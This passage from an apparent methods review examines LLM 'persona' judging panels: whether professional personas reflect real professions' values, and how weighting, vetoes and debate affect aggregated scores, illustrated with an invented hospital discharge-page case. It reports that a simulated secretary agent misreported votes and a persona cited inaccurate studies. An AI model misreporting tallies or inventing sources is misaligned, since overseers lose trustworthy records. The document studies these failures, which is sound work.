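Each persona then completed a standard questionnaire on the same five foundations. For personas with a biography and moral scores, the answers correlated with those scores at 0.60 to 0.67 on four foundations and 0.18 on authority. For personas with only a biography, the correlations were mostly weak, which is unsurprising because all 25 had the same job, and a job title can't distinguish between people who share it. The stronger correlations don't show that the model knows how executives think, because the scores were in the prompt and the questionnaire mostly measured whether the model used them.

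181 virtual executives judged six dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. The human answers for comparison came from a 2015 study of the general population. People who cared more about harm or purity found the killing less acceptable, with a standardised regression coefficient of about −0.25 for each. When the virtual executives could draw on all five of their scores, the coefficients were close to zero (−0.11 to 0.04 for harm and −0.04 to 0.04 for purity).

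Garzon-Vico and colleagues suggest that this weaker aversion to harm is realistic, because executives tend to reason in a detached way about outcomes. They may be right, but no executives answered the dilemmas. Without executives' answers for comparison, a researcher can treat every match with the public as human-like reasoning and every mismatch as typical of executives, so no result could count against the personas.

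### Whose views a model expresses without a profession

The other two studies didn't test a professional persona, but they help show how a model answers without one. If a model already answers like a lawyer by default, adding "You are a lawyer" may change little.

In one of Arbel's three experiments, a consumer learns from a salesperson and a flyer that there is no fee, then discovers a charge of $2.99 on every payment, which the fine print allows. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. An earlier study had put the same questions to laypeople and to people with legal training. (Arbel's main text describes the second group as drawn from Harvard and Yale law schools, while a footnote describes them as clerks in California courts.)

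The eight models played ordinary Americans, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education. All eight rated enforceability highest and fairness lowest. Both the laypeople and the legally trained group did too, so this ordering can't show which group a model resembles. Arbel therefore measured the distance between each model's three average ratings and those of each group. Five models were closer to the laypeople and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would be closer to the laypeople 36% of the time.

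Compared with a prompt that assigned no role, the lay personas moved six of the eight models towards the lay ratings, by about 0.3 points per question on average. But some models still answered more like lawyers than like the consumers they were playing. If a panel uses the same model for a "lawyer" and a "consumer", the two may therefore differ less than real lawyers and consumers would, or differ on the wrong questions.

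In another of Arbel's experiments, models matched the order of people's priorities but exaggerated their size. People rated, on a 21-point scale, how negligent someone was for not taking a safety precaution. Their ratings were 4.98 points harsher when 90% of others took the precaution than when 10% did, but only 1.1 points harsher when the precaution was cheap, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. What others did also had the larger effect on models playing ordinary people, but the two effects were 9.71 and 4.41 points, about twice and four times as large as in people. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than how much it matters. This is important for a panel with a pass mark, because a persona can be right to object to a missing phone number and still take off too many points for it.

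Yamani and colleagues gave their models no role. They compared the answers of 15 models, eight of them in depth, with answers from a 2022 survey. Asked to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI, the eight models together picked fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, which were also the practitioners' top five. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness. Each model's ranking correlated more strongly with the practitioners' ranking (0.69 to 0.88) than with the public's (0.37 to 0.53).

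That lead disappeared when the models rated the values in specific settings, such as medicine and banking. The eight published correlations average 0.68 with practitioners and 0.70 with the public, although the researchers describe the models as closer to practitioners overall. They suggest that the models may pick up the values of developers, or of the skilled annotators who rate a model's answers during training. If so, an "AI engineer" persona could give nearly the same answers to abstract questions as a judge with no role, but the study doesn't show that this would hold for concrete questions.

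### Roles that move answers

Other studies show that a job title changes a model's answers, but they can't show whether the change brings the answers closer to the profession's views. Eren and colleagues tested 234 occupations on five open-weight models. The prompts took the form "You are an average human being working as an accountant", followed by one of ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as happiness, trust, religion and national pride. The researchers then placed each occupation on a map of national cultures, with one axis running from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values.

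The personas of counsellors, designers and education researchers scored high on self-expression. Those of accountants, insurers and security analysts were more secular and less self-expressive, while those of religious occupations were more traditional. These placements are plausible, but someone who knew no accountants or priests might guess the same. The researchers did not compare the placements with the answers of real accountants or priests.

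The prompts also asked for an "average" or "typical" person, and the analysis averaged over several such wordings. This design was meant to capture the model's general association with a job, so it reveals little about differences among people in that job.

The more useful finding for a panel designer is that most of the occupational fields stayed near Protestant Europe and its neighbours, while real countries are spread across the whole map. A nurse persona with no stated country may therefore express the values of a Western nurse, which would be a poor default for a hospital in Manila.

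*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) studied only environmental attitudes, using questions from a 2024 survey of 2,552 people in Germany. The answers produce two scores from 0 to 10, one for emotional response to environmental problems and one for thinking about them. When given no role, 19 of 31 models scored above the German average on both.

The researchers then assigned professional roles to three of the models. Models playing an employee of an environmental organisation scored higher on both measures than they did without a role. In the role of chief financial officer, they stayed closer to their usual answers but often scored lower. On average, the professional roles moved the pair of scores by 1.28 points for GPT-5.2, 1.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.03 for Grok 4.1.

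The models also changed their answers when the prompt said "I am a CFO" instead of "You are a CFO". The shift was smaller for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 and larger for Claude, at 1.93 points. A developer who mentions their own job while setting up a panel could therefore unintentionally change the judges' attitudes.

The only comparison of personas with real people here tested attitudes instead of jobs. The German survey sorts people into five types, from committed environmentalists to two kinds of opponents. Even when the prompt named one of these types, the models' scores differed from that group's actual position by 1.95 to 2.29 points on average. A job title gives the model less information, because the model has to infer the attitude as well as express it.

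### Caricature within a role

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest effect of a professional label. In one of its 12 studies, 800 personas reviewed the same patient's record for a clinical trial, with 200 personas in each of four specialist roles, including oncology pharmacists and molecular pathologists. The pharmacists prioritized whether the patient's medicines were compatible, while the molecular pathologists prioritized genetic confirmation.

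The researchers measured the link between role and priority with Cramér's V, which is 0 when knowing the role says nothing about the choice and 1 when the two are as closely linked as possible. The formula is

V = √(χ² / (N × m))

N is the number of judges, and m is one less than the number of roles or priorities, whichever is smaller. χ² is the sum of one term for each cell of the table. Each term is the squared difference between the number of judges in the cell and the number expected if role made no difference, divided by the expected number.

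This invented version has two roles and two priorities:

| Role | Medicines first | Genetic confirmation first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pharmacists | 193 | 7 |
| 200 pathologists | 7 | 193 |

If role made no difference, every cell would contain 100 judges. Each cell differs from that by 93, so χ² = 4 × 93² / 100, or about 346. With m equal to 1, V is √(346 / 400), or 0.93.

Zhu and colleagues report a V of 0.928, so the real table was probably almost as lopsided as the invented one. Without the persona descriptions, V fell to 0.063. The shorter prompts likely left out the specialist role too, in which case the model had no information about which group a judge belonged to. With 800 judges and four possible priorities, chance alone would then produce a V of about 0.06. The comparison therefore confirms that the model responded to the description, but not that it responded as a specialist would.

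A high V can come from a real difference between professions or from a lack of variety within each one. Suppose 70% of real pharmacists would put the medicines first and 30% the genetic test, with the proportions reversed among pathologists. V would then be 0.40. Personas that produced the invented table would have the right majority in both professions but would leave out nearly all of the minority. They would be caricatures, because they would take a tendency the group really has and give it to almost every member.

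Real pharmacists might also be nearly unanimous. If the record contained a dangerous drug interaction, most of them might well have put it first. The association was strong in all three models tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash), so it isn't specific to one model. However, all three could have learned the same stereotype from similar text. Zhu and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test with people.

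Such a test can be small. If only 70% of real pharmacists would put the medicines first, the chance that at least 19 of 20 would do so is less than 1%. So 20 real pharmacists reading the same record would probably be enough to expose a caricature this extreme, whereas another 180 pharmacist personas would only repeat the same choice.

### Consistency across tasks, languages and prompts

If a persona expresses the views of its profession, it should express the same views when the task changes. Yamani and colleagues tested for a similar consistency in models without a role. The models first rated six values in the abstract, then ranked software requirements that embodied those values, for applications such as a glucose monitor and a system that predicts credit card defaults. Only 17.7% of the values had the same rank in both tasks, and about 78% were within two places. For two random orderings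 of six values, the expected figures are 16.7% and 67%, so the ratings predicted the rankings poorly.

The models placed fairness among their top values in general, but it dropped when they ranked requirements. Performance wasn't among their top five values, yet it came first or second among the requirements in three of the four settings. A designer who asks a judge about its values and then has it score discharge pages may find a similar gap between its answers and its scores. The study doesn't show whether a professional role would narrow that gap. It also doesn't show whether practitioners would have been any more consistent, because they didn't do the ranking task.

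The language of the prompt can matter more than the role. Nine experts read the teacher personas' answers to the 88 dilemmas and assigned each answer to one of three stages of moral reasoning: reasoning from punishment and self-interest (stage 1), from social rules (stage 2), or from general principles (stage 3). When Jiang and colleagues switched the prompts from English to Chinese, the average stage rose by 0.85 to 0.95 for five of the 14 models and changed by 0.13 or less for the other nine. DeepSeek-V3's average, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.93.

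Teachers in different countries may well reason differently, so the shift isn't necessarily an error. But a designer who writes "You are a teacher" can't tell which country's teachers the persona represents. The stages also describe how someone argues, not what they decide, so two teachers could both reason from general principles and still disagree about whether to break a pupil's confidence.

Even a small change in the instructions can reverse a result. Garzon-Vico and colleagues ran their 181 executive personas five times under each of two prompts. When the prompt told the personas to use one moral score at a time, those who valued authority more found the killing more acceptable in all five runs. When the personas could use all five scores together, those who valued authority more found it less acceptable in four of the five runs. The researchers prefer the second prompt because its results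 varied less from run toran, but without answers from real executives, they can't tell which result is correct.

A model that imitates nurses well on one question may not do so on another, so a designer would need to check it again for each new question. In Arbel's experiment on negligence, Mistral Medium came closest to the human results, but in an experiment on whether someone who has been lied to has still consented, Grok-4-Fast came closest.

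### Professional norms and the interests of a client

Some roles involve serving an employer's interests. When the CFO persona in the environmental study played down a concern, it may have been defending the company's budget instead of expressing what finance professionals believe is right. The employee of the environmental organisation has the opposite interest. These two personas will disagree on a panel, but the disagreement may come from their employers' interests, so the designer shouldn't record it as a difference between their professions' values.

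The distinction is clearer for lawyers, because representing a client is part of their job. Suppose the developers of the discharge page add a lawyer to the panel. A persona told that it represents the hospital might ask for a warning about every possible side effect, since an omission could lead to a claim. A persona told that it represents injured patients might object that a long list hides the one warning about ibuprofen. Both personas are recognisable as lawyers, but neither expresses a view that lawyers hold as a profession. Lawyers do share professional norms, such as not misleading a court, which apply whichever side they are on.

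A designer can partly separate professional norms from client interests by running the same page with the hospital as the client, with the patient as the client, and with no client. Any part of the verdict that changes with the client reflects an interest. A part that stays the same might be a professional norm, or it might appear whatever role the model is given, so the designer also needs a run with no profession. If "You are a lawyer" with no client gives nearly the same verdict as "You are the hospital's lawyer", the model is probably answering as if the hospital were its client.

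This matters when a panel is supposed to include an independent expert. To get a lawyer's view of whether the page is honest, a designer should put that question in the prompt and say that the persona represents nobody. If the designer wants the hospital's objections instead, they should ask for those and label them as the hospital's.

### What a professional label can supply

A persona's label is most likely to affect its vocabulary, as D3's jurors and the union personas showed. But that vocabulary can make the persona more convincing than it should be, because a reader may take fluent use of nursing terms as a sign that nurses would agree with it.

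A label can also supply priorities, but only in the sense of what to look at first. The pharmacist personas consistently attended to medicines across models, which fits pharmacists' work. The designer can check this use with planted faults, without surveying the profession. But the designer can't learn from the persona how heavily pharmacists would weigh the interaction against other faults, or how many of them would put something else first.

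These studies give no good reason to believe that a persona named after a profession expresses that profession's values. None compared answers to the same normative question from a profession's members and from a persona with that profession's name. The closest comparison, with teachers, covered only personality and found that the personas were idealised versions of real teachers. The other evidence shows that roles change a model's answers and that its values can vary with the task, the language and the wording, which makes it harder to attribute any one answer to the profession.

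The discharge panel can keep its pharmacist persona, but the developers would do better to report the result as a medicines check than as the opinion of pharmacists. They could use a nurse persona to draft arguments for and against telling the man his chance of dying within five years. They would have to ask real nurses to find out which arguments nurses accept and how divided they are.

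## How to balance seats, weights and disagreement

Any rule the developers use to combine the personas' scores includes a judgment about whose view counts and how much. That judgment is easy to miss in a plain average, because averaging doesn't look like a choice.

### One page and five scores

In this invented case, three clinician personas give the page 5, 5 and 4 because its medical content is accurate. A patient and a carer each give it 2 because they can't tell from it when to call for help. The hospital sends out any page that scores 3 or more.

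| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 5 | 3.6 | Send |
| Median | The middle of 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | Send |
| Mean of the group means | (4.67 + 2 + 2) / 3 | 2.9 | Hold back |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 2 | Hold back |

The plain mean gives every persona one vote, so the clinicians have three of the five votes only because the developers wrote three clinician prompts. Averaging the group means gives each group one vote, however many personas it has. MAJ-Eval averages its stakeholder groups this way.

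Because the patient and the carer agree, any weighted average depends only on the clinicians' share of the total weight, w:

result = w × 4.67 + (1 − w) × 2

The page goes out if the clinicians hold at least 37.5% of the weight (w ≥ 0.375), because the result is then at least 3. It therefore goes out under the plain mean, which gives them 60%, but not under the mean of the group means, which gives them 33%.

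To count by group, the developers have to decide what a group is. If they treat the patient and the carer as one household, there are two groups, the result is 3.3 and they release the page. If they treat a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist as three professions, every persona is its own group and the result returns to 3.6.

An average also assumes that the patient's 2 means the same as a clinician's 2. The developers can partly check this by giving every persona the same very good and very bad pages. But an average lets a clinician's high score make up for a patient's low one, and whether that is fair is an ethical question.

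### Grounds for giving someone more weight

The next table shows the same scores weighted on five possible grounds. The weights are invented. The population row is based on 1,000 patients, 600 carers and 40 clinicians using pages like this one each year. In the expertise row, each clinician counts twice as much as the patient or the carer.

| Ground | Clinicians' share of the weight | Result | Decision |
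|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats for each group | 33% | 2.9 | Hold back |
| Share of the population | 2% | 2.1 | Hold back |
| Size of the stake | 10% | 2.3 | Hold back |
| Expertise | 75% | 4.0 | Send |
| Veto for those at risk | None | 2 | Hold back |

Giving every group the same number of seats is easy to defend when people can't agree on more precise weights. A group doesn't gain influence because the designer wrote more prompts for it, and nobody has to rate how important each group is. The drawback is that a group the page barely affects, such as the hospital's accountants, would count as much as the patients.

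Weighting by population treats each person equally instead of each group, which suits a panel meant to forecast what most users will think. Small groups then have little effect on the result. If 5% of families need an interpreter and rate the page 1, while everyone else rates it 4, the weighted result is 3.85 and the page goes out to families who can't use it. With personas, the result can also depend on very few prompts. Two prompts account for almost 98% of the result in the table, and giving the patient prompt the weight of 1,000 people doesn't make it any more like them.

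The reason for weighting by stake is that a patient who misreads the page may end up back in hospital, while the doctor who approved it may only have to take a phone call. Friedman and colleagues similarly advise giving priority to strongly affected indirect stakeholders. But stakes are hard to compare. The hospital could argue that its legal liability is the largest stake, and whoever sets the weights has to decide how much liability equals a week of illness. Having a large stake also doesn't mean that someone knows the correct dose.

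Expertise is the best reason to give a judge more weight on questions of fact. If one pharmacist notices a dangerous dose, four judges who missed it shouldn't be able to outvote her. The interface panel described earlier capped the weight that expertise could add. Problems arise when expertise on one question, such as the treatment of heart failure, earns extra weight on another, such as readability. Developers can avoid this by setting weights separately for each dimension, so that clinicians count most on medicines, and patients and carers count most on readability. They should also base a persona's weight on the planted faults it catches, not on its title.

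A veto protects people from harms that benefits to others can't make up for. It is the strictest form of the value dams described earlier and is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose each of the five personas wrongly fails a good page 10% of the time, independently of the others. Taking the minimum score, which gives all five a veto, would then block 41% of good pages (1 − 0.9⁵). If only the patient and the carer have a veto, the figure falls to 19%. If a veto counts only when that persona fails the page in at least two of three independent runs, it falls to about 5.5%, but repeated runs don't help if a persona makes the same mistake every time. Holding a page back can also do harm, because the man may go home with only his ward notes.

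### Reporting the groups separately

Instead of an average of 2.9, which hides the disagreement, the developers could report 4.7 for the clinicians, 2 for the patient and 2 for the carer, with their reasons. Readers would then see that the page satisfies the people who check it but not the people who have to use it.

Keeping the scores separate leaves the weighing to a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. Someone still has to decide, though, and a manager who wants to release the page can always point to the 4.7. It helps to set the rule for weighing the scores before anyone sees them.

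Separate scores are also awkward when the developers have 200 versions of a page to compare. They can shorten the list without weights by discarding every version for which another scores at least as well with all groups and better with at least one. The remaining versions are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other version on the list is better for one group without being worse for another. Choosing among them still requires a value judgment, as Cho and Wu (2026) point out in *AGORA* for the design of bus networks.

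### Changing who sits on the panel

The choice of panel members shapes the scores before anyone sets the weights. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) changed two members of a simulated ethics panel and compared the votes. The panel had to recommend a rule for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. OpenAI's o3 model played six personas, who made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret.

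All four options ranked patients by their chance of survival, and three got no votes from at least one of the two panels. Under "reassess and withdraw", doctors could take a ventilator from a patient who was getting worse and give it to someone else. "No withdrawal" ruled this out. "Lottery" broke ties for the last ventilator by a draw that favoured health workers and people from deprived areas. The fourth option, which gave essential workers extra points, got no votes from either panel.

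| Persona | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and withdraw | Lottery |
| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | Reassess and withdraw | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not a member |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not a member |
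| Deontologist (judges by duties) | Not a member | No withdrawal |
| Legal arbiter | Not a member | Lottery |

The lottery won 4–2 both times, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it on both panels. The other three continuing members changed their votes. (The paper's abstract gives the number of changed votes as four.) Someone who saw only the result would conclude that changing members had made no difference.

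The consequentialist persona's reversal is the most revealing. On the first panel, it calculated that withdrawing ventilators would save six to nine more lives than leaving them in place. On the second, it added estimates of the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma, which made the lottery the better option. Zohny found no clear explanation for the new figures and describes the reasoning as "adaptively convenient".

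Each panel met only once, at a temperature that allows answers to vary, so running the same panel again might have changed some votes. The repeated result may also reflect the model more than the ethics, as Zohny suggests that o3 may lean towards options that seem fair or uncontroversial. Several personas also praised the lottery for never taking a ventilator from one patient to help another, although the option's text doesn't mention withdrawing ventilators.

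Some of the evidence was also unreliable. The care ethicist persona cited two studies, with authors and years, to support claims about moral distress and public confidence, and Zohny found both attributions inaccurate. Other personas' legal and clinical claims would need checking too. Weighting personas by expertise would make this problem worse, because an invented reference can make a persona look more expert.

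### Unequal attendance in simulated transit planning

Public meetings about transport tend to attract older and richer people who own cars. Cho and Wu built AGORA to estimate how much this affects the resulting plans. They created 64 personas and chose eight for each meeting, using one of eight selection methods. One method produced a representative mix, and the other seven favoured particular groups, such as affluent older residents, car owners or people who depend on public transport.

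At each meeting, a planning agent proposed a set of routes and a program calculated their effects on passengers and operators. The personas then criticised the plan and voted on it, and the planner revised it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the criticism, the votes and the revisions. Cho and Wu ran each kind of meeting ten times on each of two standard test networks, one with 15 stops and one with 30, and kept travel demand the same.

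The mix of attendees made no statistically significant difference to the overall results on either network. Representative meetings tended to produce smaller gaps between the worst-served group and the average. Meetings dominated by people who depend on public transport produced the largest gaps, but these differences could be due to chance.

Ten runs may be too few to detect a modest effect, and a single small model played every resident, so the personas may have differed too little to produce different plans. When Cho and Wu removed the discussion, every kind of meeting ended with the same ready-made plan. They conclude that attendance affects outcomes through discussion. But a language model's revisions vary from run to run, so discussion would produce some differences between meetings even if attendance had no effect.

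Discussion made a much larger difference than who attended. On the smaller network, the plan chosen without discussion let 99% of passengers travel without changing routes. After discussion, 77% to 80% could do so, for every kind of meeting, while the operator's costs fell by more than half. This may be a reasonable trade, but meetings full of people who depend on public transport accepted it in 90% of runs, the same rate as meetings full of car owners. Including a persona for a group does little for that group if the persona doesn't argue for its interests.

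Cho and Wu also tested acceptance gates, which are conditions that a plan must meet to be accepted. The mean vote had to be at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than 20% of demand could go unserved, and no group's results could differ too much from the average. On the smaller network, the gates made the results of different meetings more alike. On the larger one, the same thresholds rejected between 50% and 80% of runs, depending on who attended, so the thresholds need to be reset for each setting.

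The discharge panel could hold back any page that a group scores more than one point below the plain mean. The invented page would fail, because the patient's score is 1.6 points below the mean. But a page that everyone scored 2 would pass, so the developers would also need to set a minimum score.

When agencies can't get a balanced audience, Cho and Wu recommend adding representative synthetic residents as a safeguard. Their results only weakly support this, and they have not yet compared the simulated meetings with real ones.

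### How dissent disappears

A fair rule for combining scores can't protect an objection that is missing from the scores. A panel can lose a minority view when designers select the judges, when a model fails to play its role, or when the judges talk to one another.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied the selection of judges in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same marking rules and reference answers. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decides the case. The rules don't specify how serious this omission is. Examiner A treated it as ruining the reasoning and gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

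None of the 26 models consistently marked as A did. On the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged 5 or more and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, averaging 2.33, but it gave one of the answers 5.5. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so the models' apparent advantage in agreement came almost entirely from the absence of the minority view.

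Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that the usual way of choosing a judge, by its agreement with the average human score, would filter out any model that shared A's view. They didn't test this, but their figures support it. The examiners' average scores for the three answers were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A model that matched A exactly would miss these averages by 3.7 points per answer, and one that matched B would miss by 1.6. Choosing by the average can also favour a judge that represents none of the examiners. A model that gave every answer 5 would miss by less than 0.2, although no examiner gave any of these answers a score near 5.

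Selection can't explain why A's view was missing, because the study included all 26 models. The evidence comes from only one dissenting examiner and three answers to the same question. The models had no personas, so a prompt that spelled out A's reading of the rules might have led them to reproduce it. A designer who knows of a minority view can at least try spelling it out in a prompt.

Even a persona written to disagree may not disagree. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models hold 40 assemblies to draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each assembly, one model played all the characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and a secretary who collected the proposals and counted the votes. Half of the assemblies also had an adversary, the "Hegemon".

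The adversary voted against anywhere from 0% to 94% of proposed provisions, depending on the model. With two of the six models, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, it voted for every provision. Its opening proposals in those assemblies were indistinguishable from the cooperative characters' proposals, so the role had failed before anyone could put pressure on it. A designer can catch this by reading each persona's first answer before the discussion starts.

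Where the adversary opposed the others, its opposition made no measurable difference to the themes of the final text. Under majority rule, one opponent out of six can't defeat a provision. The votes against a provision appeared in the record but not in the constitution, which is a reason to publish the votes with the result.

Ricaud and Galushko also found sources of influence that no voting rule would reveal. An expert on digital rights spoke first in every assembly because its file name came first in the alphabet. It supplied 36% of the traceable clauses, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular characters. Because the order never changed, the expert's subject may explain some of this lead. The secretary also misreported some of the votes. Developers can randomise the speaking order and count the votes with an ordinary program.

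Discussion can then remove initial dissent. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer factual questions and school mathematics problems, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. In 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, the majority answer was less accurate after debate than before. Accuracy fell most, from 40% to 28%, when a group of one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models took a test of general knowledge.

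Models more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than a wrong answer to a right one. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group agreed with them. Promising the models a reward for correct answers didn't reliably help.

The three models were small and are now old, and every question had a right answer. A patient persona's opinion of a page can't be checked against a right answer, so a change in that opinion can't be called an error on the same grounds. The tendency of a lone dissenter to give way is still a concern, because a stakeholder panel often has only one member from each minority. Wynn and colleagues suggest giving more weight in a debate to models with more expertise. That may help with questions of fact, but on the discharge panel it could add to the pressure on the patient persona to give way.

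Suppose the patient reads the clinicians' reasons and raises the score from 2 to 4. The mean of the group means rises from 2.9 to 3.6, and the page goes out, although nobody has explained when to call for help. The developers can guard against this by recording every score before the discussion and asking for a reason whenever a score changes. The change is justified if the clinicians pointed out a phone number on the back of the page. But if the patient changed the score only because the clinicians were satisfied, the first score is the better record of the patient's view.

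### Which judges to call

Every extra judge costs money, and duplicates distort the result. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, offer a rule for deciding which judges to use. It requires a set of examples that already have correct labels, such as "acceptable" (1) or "unacceptable" (0). For each combination of verdicts that the panel returns, the predicted label is the average label of the examples with that combination. The panel's error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the labels, and

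gain from a judge = error without the judge − error with the judge

In an invented example, the clinician persona judges 100 labelled pages. It passes 60, of which 48 are acceptable, and fails 40, of which 8 are acceptable. The predicted probability that a page is acceptable is therefore 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a fail, and the mean squared error is 0.16.

- A pharmacist persona that always returns the clinician's verdict leaves the error at 0.16. It is a copy, and the developers should drop it.
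- A patient persona agrees with all 40 fails but passes only 40 of the 60 pages that the clinician passed. Of those 40, 38 are acceptable, compared with 10 of the other 20. The error falls to 0.133, a gain of 0.027. This persona is a complement, and the developers should use it on every page.
- An interpreter persona reduces the error by 0.08 on the 5% of pages that go to families who speak little English, and does nothing elsewhere. Its overall gain is only 0.004. It is a specialist, and the developers should use it on those pages alone.

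In most of their tests, Zhu and colleagues required a gain of at least 0.005. The procedure adds the judge with the largest gain, recalculates the gains of the rest, and stops when none reaches the threshold. The order matters because a judge is a copy only relative to the judges already on the panel. If the pharmacist had joined first, the clinician would have been the copy.

On a benchmark in which judges choose the answer that better follows an instruction, this rule reached 73.3% accuracy with an average of 3.5 judges per item. A panel of all seven judges reached 66.9%, and the best single judge reached 68.2%. On some other tasks, using every judge and learning from labelled examples how to combine them gave the lowest error.

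Zhu and colleagues also added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Their rule ignored the copies, but the error of a jury that weighted judges by their estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286 on the same benchmark. The three clinicians on the discharge panel could have a similar effect if they are near-copies of one another. But removing two of them wouldn't settle the decision, because the plain mean would be exactly 3 if a clinician who gave 5 remained, and 2.7 if the one who gave 4 did.

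The rule depends on the labels, so where values are in dispute, treating one group's verdict as correct can make a faithful persona look redundant, as described earlier. If the hospital's clinicians wrote the labels and the clinician persona predicted them perfectly, no other judge could reduce the error. The rule would then drop the patient persona as redundant, however closely it matched real patients. If patients wrote the labels and the patient persona predicted them perfectly, the rule would drop the clinician persona instead.

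Averaging the two groups' labels would hide which group had objected. The developers could instead collect labels from each group and apply the rule to each set, keeping any persona that helps predict at least one group's verdicts. They would then know which judges predict clinicians' verdicts and which predict patients', but would still have to decide what to do with a page that only the clinicians accept.
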